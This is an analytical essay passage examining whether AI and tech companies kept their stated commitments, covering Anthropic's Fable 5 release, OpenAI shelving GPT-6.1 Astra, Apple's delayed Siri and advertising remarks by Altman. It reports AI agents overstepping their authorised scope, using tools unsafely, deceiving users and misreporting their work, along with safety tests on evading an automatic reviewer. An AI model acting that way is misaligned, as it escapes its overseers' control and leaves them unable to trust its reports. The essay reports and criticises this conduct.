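The company also had commercial reasons to release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic had confidentially filed papers for a stock-market flotation just over a week earlier. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Anthropic's earlier actions are better evidence than this statement, which a греedy company would make as readily as an honest one. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double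 the number of people working on the safeguards, and it accepted classifiers broad enough to annoy paying customers. It reached a release quickly by making the product worse on sensitive subjects. That is a reasonable way to satisfy a safety condition, and it would be an odd choice for a company that did not take the condition seriously.

#### Was the April announcement publicity?

DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reported that some observers thought Anthropic dwelt on the dangers of Mythos to persuade the market that it had the most powerful technology. The suspicion is natural, because a company flatters itself when it says its product is too powerful to sell, and Anthropic published a report of more than 200 pages on a model that most readers could not use. If the model goes on sale nine weeks later, the warning looks like early advertising for it.

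The first news of the model came from a data leak in March, which counts against the publicity theory because Anthropic did not choose when the attention began. The company also lost nine weeks of public sales by withholding the model. And the theory holds only if the danger was exaggerated, since a true warning is useful to the people it warns, whatever its effect on the company's image. Willison, who was among those denied access, wrote at the time that "the security risks really are credible here". The US government evidently took the risks seriously in June, when it switched off a product over a fairly minor bypass.

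Publicity may well have affected how Anthropic presented the decision. But the April statement would be dishonest only if the company had not believed in the risk, or had already decided to release the model in June whatever the tests found. Internal launch schedules from April would be the best evidence of whether it had already made that decision.

### The limit that Fable 5's users could not see

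Anthropic handled another of Fable 5's restrictions much worse. At launch, it deliberately weakened the model's help for people building advanced AI systems, such as those designing training software. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic explained in the system card that it would "limit effectiveness through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors" and light retraining. Steering vectors adjust a model's internal activations. Users got no notice when this was happening.

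Anyone who read far enough into the system card could learn of the policy, but Anthropic hid its effect on individual conversations. A researcher who asked for help with a training pipeline would receive a weakened answer and have every reason to think it was the model's best. Even a researcher who had read the system card could not tell which answers were affected.

The launch announcement made this worse. Anthropic said it would discuss "each of Fable 5's new safeguards in turn", then described classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and copying, but not the hidden limit. When these classifiers diverted a request, it said, "Users will be informed whenever this occurs". Anthropic also said that in the more than 95% of sessions with no diversion, Fable 5 performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 had no such limit, that could not be true of sessions in which the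 hidden limit reduced Fable 5's performance. Such sessions may have been too rare to affect the average, but the users in them were the people who needed to know about the limit.

The policy drew strong criticism. The policy analyst Dean W. Ball called it "shockingly hostile" to degrade the model's work on machine learning without telling the user. On 11 June, two days after the launch, Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that Anthropic was reversing the policy. Under the new rule, the model refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model, and notifies the user in both cases.

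Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped keeping it secret. The remaining dispute is about competition. *Behold Mythos!* compared the restriction to Microsoft forbidding people to write rival software on Windows, and called it troubling even with a notice. But a company is not deceiving anyone when it openly refuses to help its competitors.

Unlike the decision to release Fable 5, this change did not follow from any test. Anthropic knew on 9 June that users would not be told, because it had designed the limit that way. Over the next two days it learned how angry people were. Anthropic had decided to notify cyberattackers even though a notice might help them work around a limit, so that risk seems a weak reason for not notifying these users. It deserves credit for reversing quickly and for describing the policy in the system card, which a company planning a lasting secret would not do, but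 neither makes the original design honest. For two days it gave some customers worse answers while letting them believe otherwise. If it said it changed the policy because it listened to feedback, that would still leave the original decision unexplained.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, shelved before its release

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled it after safety tests. The model would have succeeded GPT-6 Astra and powered ChatGPT and the company's programming tool, Codex. The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on 28 September, and OpenAI confirmed it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives her full statement, which also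 criticised how the model reported its own work to users.

*GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026) quotes the Journal's description of the failures. The model would push ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and at times inaccurately described what it had done. These faults are worse together because an agent that oversteps its instructions and then misreports what it did is hard to correct.

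OpenAI had planned an October release but, as far as outsiders can tell, had not promised customers that date, and it told people when the plan changed. The size of the change was a little unclear at first. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay, whereas Stanciuc reported that the company would not ship the model and would work on making its next ones safer.

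#### The standard OpenAI had described four weeks earlier

OpenAI had already used this standard in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, where it said it had "especially focused" on whether GPT-6 Astra respected security restrictions and stayed within its authorised scope. One of the two tests it described checked whether the model would look for a way round an automatic reviewer that had just refused one of its commands. GPT-6 Astra never did. The other test gave models very hard hacking exercises and left the surrounding computer systems as bait. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those systems in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none.

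In the same post, OpenAI called for "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient". When the next model did worse on the same kind of behaviour, the company slowed down. This is more likely if OpenAI meant what it wrote on 1 September than if it was only trying to look good.

OpenAI still had not said what score a model must reach. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly defined "scope and authorisation". He wanted independent oversight so that such choices would not depend on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's added that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Outsiders can see whether the model did better or worse on OpenAI's tests, but not by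 how much or how close it came to passing.

#### What a decision against commercial interest shows

Shelving a finished model is expensive. OpenAI postponed its release the day before its annual developer conference. *OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same day, faster at an unchanged price. People rightly give weight to costly behaviour, because a company that cares nothing for its safety tests has little reason to lose money over them.

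But withholding the model may have been in OpenAI's interest if one looks more than a month ahead. OpenAI's agents had entered an Australian government health portal without authorisation in June and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. The week before the announcement, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were to meet President Trump the following day. If OpenAI had released a model it knew was worse at staying within its instructions, and that model had then broken into something, the company would have been in serious trouble.

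The stated reason may still be true, since fear of an accident is a good reason to heed a test that predicts accidents. But the decision is weaker evidence than it first appears of OpenAI's character and of what the company would do in an uneventful year without outside scrutiny.

A second possibility is that GPT-6.1 Astra was disappointing and OpenAI cited safety because it sounded better. Reece guessed that OpenAI had arranged the newspaper story to lower expectations before the conference, which is plausible and fairly innocent. A false safety excuse seems less likely, because companies trying to drop a weak product without embarrassment do not usually volunteer that the product deceives its users, especially just before a meeting at the White House. The publicity theory also fits this case less well than it fits GPT-2 and Mythos Preview. Those models were withheld because of how capable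 they were, which is at least partly a boast, whereas OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it behaved badly.

One shelved model also does not show how consistently a company applies its standards, because the public is much less likely to hear about a model that narrowly failed and was released anyway than about one that failed and was withheld. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield, another of the Science Media Centre's experts, welcomed the decision but called it one small step, and wanted governments, not AI companies, to lead in setting enforceable rules.

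Judging a decision by whether it serves the company's interest can also mislead when the decision is profitable. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 was profitable, so it attracts suspicion that the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra does not. But if Anthropic's safeguards worked, the release followed its stated plan. The profit is a reason to check the safeguards more carefully, but it doesn't show whether they worked.

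### Writing a condition that can fail

Anthropic could have written in April that it would release a Mythos-class model once outside testers had spent 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak and the classifiers blocked fewer than 1% of harmless programming requests. In June, anyone could then have seen that the bug bounty met the first condition, argued about whether the AI Security Institute's partial success should count, and asked for the missing figure for the second. People would have been arguing about evidence, with much less room to guess at motives.

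A company can have decent reasons to avoid such precision. Nobody knew in April which tests would matter most by June, and a bad threshold can be worse than none. A company that has published a target score may also train its model to reach it. Barez warned of this in the OpenAI case, saying that better results on the tests that revealed a problem do not show that the underlying problem has gone.

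A condition can also become obsolete. If OpenAI had promised in 2019 to withhold GPT-2 until detectors caught 99% of its text, by November the promise would have protected nobody, because other people's models were already available. OpenAI could have avoided this by including an escape clause in February, saying it would reconsider if somebody else published an equally capable model. It already expected that to happen, and the clause would have had no downside. Readers could then have checked the November release against the February text instead of taking the company's word for its original plan.

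## Apple's delayed Siri and the claim that the first design failed

In 2024 Apple advertised a much more capable version of Siri, its voice assistant, before finishing it, and in March 2025 it postponed the release. Critics accused Apple of having shown something that did not exist. Its executives replied that a first design had worked and that they had expected to release it, but it had turned out to be too unreliable. Their explanation is probably true in outline, but it answers only part of the complaint.

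### From the June 2024 keynote to Siri AI

On 10 June 2024, at its annual developer conference, Apple introduced Apple Intelligence, its name for a set of AI features. The most ambitious were three new abilities for Siri, which would draw on the user's own messages, emails and files (Apple called this "personal context"), understand what was on the screen, and carry out tasks inside apps. In the keynote video, a presenter asked Siri when her mother's flight was landing. In that day's press release, Apple used the present tense, writing that Apple Intelligence "understands personal context".

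Three months later Apple launched the iPhone 16, which it called "built for Apple Intelligence" in its press release of 9 September 2024. In a second announcement that day, Apple said some features would arrive in October, "with additional features launching in the coming months". It also ran a television commercial in which someone asked Siri for the name of a man from a meeting at a café a couple of months earlier. The phones went on sale in September without any Apple Intelligence features. Apple added many of them in software updates between October 2024 and March 2025, but not the new Siri.

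On 7 March 2025 an Apple spokesperson said, "It's going to take us longer than we thought to deliver on these features". Apple now expected to release them "in the coming year". It gave no reason and withdrew the commercial the same day, according to the *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), which the law firm Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check filed for a group of Apple's shareholders. "The coming year" could have meant the next twelve months. Only in June did Apple confirm, in Tom's Guide's *Apple WWDC Interview*, that it meant 2026.

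Tsai's blog post *Delayed Siri Features Settlement* (2026) lists a further delay in February 2026, by which time Apple planned to run the new Siri on Google's Gemini models. Apple announced "Siri AI", with personal context and awareness of the screen, in a press release on 8 June 2026. Axios (2026) reported that developers could have it at once and that a consumer test version would follow "later this year", though not at first in the European Union or China. Ordinary users therefore still did not have the new Siri two years after the keynote.

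### The explanation, and the evidence for it

Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, explained the delay in interviews in June 2025. Apple had planned two versions of the new Siri's underlying design. The first was working shortly before the 2024 conference, and Cult of Mac quotes Federighi as saying that Apple had "high confidence" in it. He also says in heise online's *Apple software boss* that Apple meant to release it by December 2024 or, failing that, by spring. Engineers improved it for months before concluding that the design's limits would keep it below the quality customers needed, and Apple then switched to the second version.

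Walker, the senior director who ran Apple's Siri division, had given much the same reason in private three months earlier. He told a staff meeting in March 2025 that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Willison (2025), in *Apple's Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, quotes the figures from Bloomberg's report of the meeting. At those rates, someone who made five requests would have a 13% to 33% chance of all five working. Some of Walker's listeners had been testing the software, so they would have known if he had made the numbers up.

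The best support for Federighi comes from a former senior engineer on whom Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check rely against Apple. The engineer, who joined the work on Apple Intelligence in September 2024, describes colleagues working late, at weekends and over holidays to get the software onto phones for internal testing by December. The engineer's team then narrowed its work to the features that Apple had shown in public. Apple is unlikely to have done this if it never meant to release the new Siri.

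But the same account makes Apple's forecast look bad. If the engineer is right, the software that Apple had hoped to sell by December didn't reach a test phone until December or January, and even then the team gave it only a 50% chance of running.

### What Apple let outsiders see

John Gruber, who has written about Apple for two decades, made the best-known case against the company in *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino* (Daring Fireball, 2025). He ranks unreleased features by how much a company will let outsiders do with them.

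1. The company's own staff demonstrate the feature in front of reporters.
2. Reporters try it themselves under supervision.
3. Developers and enthusiasts use a test version on their own devices.
4. Ordinary customers have it.

After the June 2024 keynote, Apple staff demonstrated several features to small groups of journalists. Gruber watched a staff member use a writing tool to make an email friendlier. He learned that the wording varied a little between groups, so he concluded that the demonstration was live. Nobody outside Apple saw the new Siri work, either then or at the iPhone launch in September. Every Apple Intelligence feature that had shipped by March 2025 was one Apple had been able to demonstrate the previous June. Gruber put the new Siri at level zero, "vaporware", and accused Apple of telling a story that some people inside the company must have known was untrue.

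Federighi replied in an interview with the Wall Street Journal, "We were filming real working software, with a real large language model" (quoted in iphonewalle's *Apple Says Personalized Siri Features Shown at WWDC Last Year Were 'Real'*, 2025).

Gruber then asked several engineers at Apple, who told him that before the keynote they had never seen a version of the iPhone's software with this feature. They found that very unusual, because their jobs would normally have given them access to one. Gruber also points out in Daring Fireball's *Apple's Spin on the Personalized Siri Apple Intelligence Reset* (2025) that the keynote video cuts away from the phone at every step and never shows a request and its result in one shot. Apple's rules require that a presenter be able to perform any keynote demonstration in a single take. He heard that Apple made the cuts partly because Siri took so long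 to answer.

These accounts may be compatible. If Apple had a slow prototype on a few machines, Federighi could truthfully say that the software was real, and most engineers could truthfully say that they had never seen it. Gruber eventually took a similar view, granting that Apple had "working code" in June 2024 and saying he was "quite certain" its executives believed they could release the feature within the year. The two sides in a later consumer lawsuit also agreed, in Landsheft and Apple's *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), that their investigation had confirmed the features' "existence, development, and marketing". But lawyers negotiated that wording, and it doesn't specify when the features existed or how well they worked.

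Apple's refusal to demonstrate the new Siri is therefore good evidence about the state of the software but weak evidence about whether executives were sincere. Executives who honestly expected to finish by spring would have had as much reason to keep reporters away from a slow prototype as executives who were bluffing. The refusal does make the "high confidence" look careless, as does a report by The Information, which the shareholders cite, that the Siri team was still arguing in June 2024 over whether to build the system on one AI model or two.

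The video is harder to excuse. People watching a product demonstration assume the product behaves roughly as shown. If Apple edited out long waits without telling viewers, it misled them, even though the software in the video was real.

### Three claims, and the one that engineering cannot explain

Apple made three different claims about the new Siri. Two appear in a single footnote on its website, and the third was at the top of the same page.

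| Claim | Kind of statement | Apple's words | Does the failed first design answer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The features would come | Plan | "Some features will become available in software updates" | Yes |
| They would come by a certain time | Prediction | "in the coming months" | Yes, until executives learned otherwise |
| Buyers could have them with the phone | Present fact | "Apple Intelligence. Available Now." | No |

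Apple kept the plan but replaced a design it had found inadequate, which is ordinary engineering. Buyers still have a grievance, because Apple had used the plan to sell them phones. A warning in March 2025 was of little use to someone who had bought a phone the previous September. As Tsai points out, people can't easily return a phone months later, when they have probably got rid of their old one.

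The failed design can also excuse the missed date if Apple discovered the failure after giving the date, but only until the people in charge knew about it. According to the shareholders' witness, Federighi and probably the chief executive, Tim Cook, tried the software in December 2024 or January 2025, and staff were told that Apple could not release it in that state. Apple announced the delay on 7 March. Bloomberg reported that engineers had been rushing to fix bugs since mid-February, so Apple's leaders may still have hoped for a spring release. But Apple left the commercial up during those weeks, while people were choosing phones. A company that has begun to doubt a forecast may reasonably wait before withdrawing it, but should stop using it in advertising while it waits.

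The third claim was untrue whichever design Apple used, because no customer had either. Federighi's account makes Apple's position on this claim worse. If Apple planned to release the new Siri in December or the following spring, it knew in October that the new Siri was not available. Stronger evidence that the schedule was honest therefore makes it harder to argue that Apple was mistaken about what was already on the phones.

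Apple could have made this mistake without anyone deciding to lie. Some Apple Intelligence features were available from 28 October 2024, and the web page's writers may have had those in mind. But Apple had put finished and unfinished features under one name, so a heading that was true of the writing tools misled readers about Siri. An honest account of that mistake would have to explain who approved the page, and version one would be irrelevant to it.

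### The advertising industry's ruling

The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's body for checking the accuracy of advertisements, reviewed Apple's on its own initiative. In *Apple Intelligence* (April 2025), it found that Apple's page conveyed that the updated Siri "was available as part of the iPhone 16 launch, which it was not". It reached the same conclusion about several other features, which Apple had released by then but had advertised too early.

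Apple argued that it had told people the truth in a footnote on the page, which said features would arrive "in the coming months", and in press releases and support pages that listed what was ready. The division replied that the footnote was too small and too far from the claims, that the page did not link to the other material, and that a disclosure cannot contradict the main message. By the time of the ruling, Apple had added a bold notice under each Siri feature saying "This feature is in development and will be available with a future software update", which the division accepted. Apple could have printed that sentence from the start, though it might have lost some sales.

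MacRumors' *Apple Complies With Recommendation to Remove 'Available Now' From Apple Intelligence Page* (2025) reports that Apple removed "Available Now" on 31 March 2025, more than three weeks after it announced the delay. In its formal response, Apple said it disagreed with the findings about "features that are available to users now", but it did not say it disagreed about Siri.

The ruling is good evidence that the claim was false, but it is not by itself evidence that Apple meant to deceive. The division did not consider what anyone at Apple believed. Advertisers must be able to support every message that a reasonable person would take from an advertisement, whether they intended it or not. The ruling also has no legal force, and it does not cover the television commercial, which Apple agreed to withdraw permanently.

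### How the law treats forecasts and sales talk

US law treats statements about the future more leniently than statements about the present. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies a "safe harbour" when shareholders sue them over forward-looking statements, which include management's plans for products. A company is protected if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and attached a meaningful warning about what could go wrong, or if the shareholders fail to prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. Congress wanted companies to be able to publish forecasts without being sued over each one that failed.

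"We expect to release this by spring" can qualify for this protection, but "this is available now" cannot. Companies sometimes put both in one sentence, and in *Quality Systems* (2017) the federal appeals court whose territory includes California held that the forecast does not protect the part about the present. (Opinions have a test of their own, from the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* decision.)

Courts also disregard puffery, which is praise so vague that no reasonable person would rely on it. Apple's description of its system as "helpful and relevant" is a fair example, because nobody could prove it false. Apple also told customers that they could say "Send the email I drafted to April and Lilly" and Siri would know which email they meant. That claim is much too specific to be puffery, because a buyer can test it by saying those words to the phone.

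The safe harbour covers only private suits under the securities laws, so it does not protect a company from customers' claims. Under California's consumer statutes, the main test is whether an advertisement is likely to deceive a reasonable consumer, and for most such claims the customer need not prove that the company meant to deceive. Shareholders who allege fraud must show intent or something close to it. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Tellabs* (2007), they must also plead facts that make a guilty explanation at least as convincing as any innocent one. Judges who apply that rule make a rough comparison of the kind a likelihood ratio expresses.

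### The two lawsuits

Peter Landsheft, an iPhone buyer, sued Apple on 19 March 2025, and seven similar cases later joined his. The customers argued that Apple had misled them into paying more for their phones, as The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026) explains. Apple asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because the customers had not alleged that they relied on any misstatement. In May 2026 the two sides filed a settlement in which Apple agreed to pay $250 million but denied wrongdoing.

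A judge gave the $250 million settlement preliminary approval in July. Buyers can claim until 21 December 2026, according to AppleInsider's *Claim your $25 in Apple's $250 million settlement over delayed Siri features* (2026), and final approval is unlikely before late February 2027. Owners should receive $25 for each eligible phone, or up to $95 if few people claim. The Next Web puts the number of eligible owners at roughly 36 million. Even before lawyers' fees, the fund could pay $25 for only ten million phones, so the parties evidently expect most owners not to claim.

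The settlement is weak evidence about Apple's honesty. Innocent companies also pay to end lawsuits, and Apple could have lost under consumer law even if it never intended to deceive anyone. The agreement forbids both sides from suggesting that anything was proven about Apple's conduct.

The shareholders' case depends much more on what executives knew. The lead plaintiff, South Korea's National Pension Service, alleges that Apple barely had a working prototype when it announced the new Siri. In February 2026, Apple asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected, according to Firstpost's *Apple seeks dismissal of fraud lawsuit over Siri AI, Epic injunction* (2026).

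That is a reasonable answer to a complaint about the date, which mattered most to investors. The shareholders' complaint quotes Citi analysts who had expected the new Siri in April or May 2025, so the heading "Available Now" had not fooled them. It was much more likely to fool someone choosing a phone in a shop. The false heading could therefore be serious in the customers' case but minor in the shareholders'.

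No court has decided whether Apple committed fraud over Siri. On 17 July 2026 the judge paused the shareholders' case, which also covers Apple's App Store, until the Supreme Court rules in a separate App Store dispute. Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check lists the next conference for 2 February 2027. According to the former engineer, Walker and Apple's head of AI received weekly progress updates from September 2024 to February 2025. If the case goes ahead, these updates may be the most useful evidence, because they would show when "the coming months" stopped being an honest forecast.

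## Remarks that were taken for promises

Apple's customers could point to a printed claim that was false on the day they read it. People who think an organisation has broken a promise often have weaker evidence, such as a private conversation, a remark on stage or a headline. The organisation can reply that it never promised anything. Anthropic employees have said this about the company's supposed promise not to lead the AI race, and Nvidia's chief executive has said it about a $100 billion investment. Sam Altman could say it about his remarks on advertising.

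Such a reply can be true and still leave a lot to answer for.

### Three ways an opinion can mislead

US courts take their test for misleading opinions from the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing home residents. In the registration statement that US law required it to file before selling shares to the public, it said it believed its contracts were "in compliance with applicable federal and state laws". The federal government later sued Omnicare for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued it too. The funds argued, in part, that Omnicare's opinion was untrue simply because it had turned out to be wrong. They did not accuse Omnicare of lying.

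The Court rejected that argument. Listeners understand from the words "we believe" that the speaker may be mistaken, so a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact if it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead in three ways. Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the decision, illustrated them with a chief executive who says, "I believe our TVs have the highest resolution available on the market".

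1. She does not hold the opinion, because she knows that her company's televisions come second.
2. She holds it but backs it up with a false fact, such as a patented technology that the company does not use.
3. She holds it but leaves out something surprising about its basis, for example that she has never looked at her competitors' specifications.

Speakers do not have to disclose every doubt. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior colleague has reservations, a company may say that it believes the practice is lawful without mentioning the reservations. People expect more checking behind a formal filing than behind an off-the-cuff remark, and more behind "1.3 million TVs in our warehouse" than behind "enough supply". They also assume more when the speaker has information they cannot get.

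None of the remarks discussed below appeared in a registration statement, and the law that the pension funds used does not require proof of intent to deceive. But Kagan drew on older, more general rules about misrepresentation, which also make sense for plans. A person who announces a plan usually implies that he knows of nothing that makes it completely unrealistic.

### The belief that Anthropic would stay behind the frontier

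In AI, "the frontier" means the most capable models in existence. Many people who worry about AI fear that each advance at the frontier makes rival companies move faster. A company that stayed slightly behind could study powerful models without speeding up the race, and some of Anthropic's early supporters believed it had promised to do this.

In late October 2022 the pseudonymous writer Gwern discussed Anthropic's plans at length with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Gwern understood that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would give the public only second-best ones and let somebody else go first. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, believed that the company had a policy of not meaningfully advancing the frontier. A critic of Anthropic later reported that another early investor, Nishad Singh, had the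 same impression.

Anthropic's employees gave differing accounts of its strategy. Around the time of Claude's first release, one described the aim as staying near the front of the pack, but not at the very front. Another recalled that, before they joined, the strategy had seemed much vaguer, more a matter of thinking carefully about each release.

#### What Anthropic wrote

The words critics quote most often come from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023: "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". They are the second half of a sentence explaining why Anthropic generally doesn't publish its research on making models more capable. They give a motive for keeping papers private and are not about products, though quoted alone they look like a policy for the whole company. One defender of the company added that "wish" often doesn't express an intention,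 as in "I wish I didn't have to do this".

The next few lines are closer to what Gwern heard. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It wrote that it had begun to deploy Claude only once the gap between Claude and "the public state of the art" was smaller. The passage describes what the company had done, with no statement that it would continue, although a reader could reasonably infer that Anthropic avoided releasing models far ahead of everyone else's.

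Elsewhere in the post, the company said it planned to make "externally legible commitments" about when it would develop more capable models, so it evidently did not think it had made them yet.

#### Claude 3 Opus

On 4 March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and announced that the Claude 3 family "sets new industry benchmarks". Willison, in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, called Opus the first model whose published scores consistently beat those of OpenAI's GPT-4, then about a year old. On 27 March Willison (2024) noted that Opus had also overtaken GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by the votes of people comparing their answers.

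People who thought Anthropic had made a promise were dismayed, although it was not obvious that the company had broken one. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that other engineers had reported higher scores for a newer version of GPT-4. One reader collected the published figures and found the newer GPT-4 ahead on every test with published scores for both models. So even if Anthropic had promised not to advance the frontier "meaningfully", it could still have been keeping its word that month. That defence does not cover its later models, which have repeatedly been the most capable on the market.

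Anthropic stated its strategy openly in the launch announcement, describing "being at the frontier" as the best way to steer AI towards good outcomes. But the announcement did not mention that anyone had previously understood the strategy differently, and critics complained that Anthropic never explained this to them. When one critic raised Moskovitz's belief with several employees, some answered that there had been no explicit commitment, only the company's working priorities at the time.

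#### Four explanations

The critics and defenders between them have offered at least four innocent or guilty explanations. Each would have left different traces.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The listeners read too much into it | Notes or emails from 2022 in which Amodei described a current approach that might change |
| Amodei spoke carelessly | Conflicting impressions among listeners, whether or not Anthropic needed anything from them, and prompt corrections when he heard of a mistake |
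| He changed his mind | Internal plans from 2022 to release only second-best models, and later plans that dropped the idea |
| He was deliberately vague | Messages showing that he knew people had heard a promise and preferred to leave it that way |

Almost none of this evidence is public, but the delay to Claude is. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the spring of 2022 but held it back, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and took the market. A company that only wanted to sound responsible would be unlikely to have given up that opportunity. The delay is therefore evidence that Anthropic really did intend in 2022 to avoid going first, even if that intention later changed.

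That makes a change of mind quite likely, and the employees' talk of priorities "at the time" fits that explanation. The rise of ChatGPT is an obvious possible cause. The wording may still have been careless or calculated, since a person can describe a real plan in terms that make it sound permanent.

Critics put much weight on how the misunderstanding helped Anthropic attract money and staff from people worried about AI. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because an honest misunderstanding would have helped in the same way. It would be a better sign of deliberate vagueness if Amodei had told different audiences incompatible things. The critics think they have found this in a leaked pitch to investors, which predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Gwern replied that the two accounts were compatible, since a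 company could train the best model and sell only a lesser one. That is logically correct, but an investor who had read only the pitch might have been surprised to learn that the company planned to sell only the lesser model.

Some onlookers thought that nobody should have believed in such a promise anyway, because companies with billions of dollars of other people's money don't hold back their best products for long. This is good advice for listeners but a poor defence for a speaker. If Amodei gave Moskovitz an assurance, it does not matter that a more cynical investor would have ignored it. (Employees' assurances about Anthropic's later scaling policy led to a similar argument.)

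Most likely, Anthropic had a real plan, several people heard it as something firmer, and the company dropped it without telling them. It may not have broken a promise, but those who had invested or taken jobs because of the plan had good reason to feel badly treated.

### Altman and the "last resort"

Altman's remarks about advertising are much easier to check because he made them in public. On 1 May 2024 he spoke in Harvard's Memorial Church to over a thousand students, by Harvard Magazine's (2024) count. Someone asked whether OpenAI would ever consider advertisements. SmarterX's *Sam Altman Said He 'Hates Ads.' Now They're Coming to ChatGPT* gives much of his answer, which began, "I will disclose just as a personal bias that I hate ads". He said ads had given the early internet a business model but had set users' incentives somewhat against those of the companies serving them. He found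 the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", and added, "I kind of think of ads as a last resort for us".

He also said, "I'm not saying OpenAI would never consider ads." Windows Central's *OpenAI could lose ChatGPT's unique selling point by chasing intrusive revenue streams* quotes this remark, but many later accounts leave it out. According to B&T's *AI Has Put World In Danger, But We Might Take Ads*, he had already told US legislators that he preferred subscriptions but would not rule out advertising.

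Most of the Harvard answer is opinion, and Altman labelled it as a bias. "Last resort" goes a little further, because it implies that OpenAI would try other ways of making money first. Altman came closest to a promise on a different subject, when he told the students that they would see OpenAI do much more to improve the free version of ChatGPT (Tubefilter, *OpenAI's CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model*, 2026).

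#### How the opinion softened

In December 2024 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company had "no active plans" for advertising but might consider it. eWeek's *OpenAI's CFO Discusses Potential ChatGPT Ads While CEO Calls It ‘Last Resort’* reported that OpenAI had recently hired advertising specialists from Google and Meta.

Altman softened his position on advertising in steps over the following year. Search Engine Land reports that in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, from March 2025, he still dismissed traditional advertising but described a kind he would be more excited to try. The Keyword reported that he said on OpenAI's podcast that he was "not totally against it" and had bought things through ads on Instagram. By October he thought there was probably "some cool ad product" that would benefit users. On 17 October, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam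 Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Search Engine Land quotes him as saying "I expect it's something we'll try at some point", though he did not think it was the company's biggest opportunity.

OpenAI announced the test three months later, on 16 January 2026, and began it on 9 February. Adults in the United States who used the free version or the $8-a-month Go plan would see labelled advertisements below ChatGPT's answers, but not near topics such as health or politics. Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT* (2026) noted that users could opt out of the ads, but those on the free version would then get fewer messages a day.

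#### Were the stated reasons the real ones?

The main reason OpenAI gave for advertising was access. In a blog post that Fortune (2026) quotes, it said that advertising would help it keep ChatGPT "available at free and affordable price points". Altman made the same case in February after Anthropic mocked the idea of ads in chatbots, writing that "access creates agency", as CX Today's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Criticizes Anthropic over Claude Advertising Campaign* reports.

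Critics pointed to a shortage of money. Olson's *ChatGPT Is Starting to Look a Lot Like Facebook* (2026) noted that OpenAI had burned through about $8 billion in 2025. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) cited leaked internal documents projecting a $14 billion loss in 2026. Tangermann's *Sam Altman Is Spiraling* added that growth in paying subscribers had slowed in important markets.

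These explanations overlap. Only about 5% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users were paying in July 2025, according to figures SmarterX cites. Serving the rest costs money, so a company would consider advertising whether it wanted to keep a free service or needed money.

However, the stated reasons are hard to reconcile with "last resort". OpenAI also said in January that its subscription and business sales were "already strong", so either it still had alternatives to advertising or it was describing its finances too favourably. The simplest explanation is that by late 2025 Altman no longer considered advertising a last resort, and his interviews from that year support this.

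Some evidence suggests that he meant it in 2024. He said similar things on more than one occasion, and he had little to gain from criticising a business that he might soon want to enter. Under the *Omnicare* test, the most damaging discovery would be a document showing that OpenAI was already preparing to sell advertising in May 2024. Even if he sincerely disliked ads, his remarks would then have given the students a misleading idea of the company's plans. Hiring advertising specialists is only slight evidence of such preparation, because a company keeping the option open hires them too.

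OpenAI explained the change poorly. Ten days after the announcement, Tubefilter observed that the company had not directly addressed what Altman said at Harvard. He could have explained in two sentences that he used to dislike the idea and why he changed his mind. Tubefilter was careless too. It dated the Harvard talk to October 2024, five months late, which made the reversal look quicker than it was.

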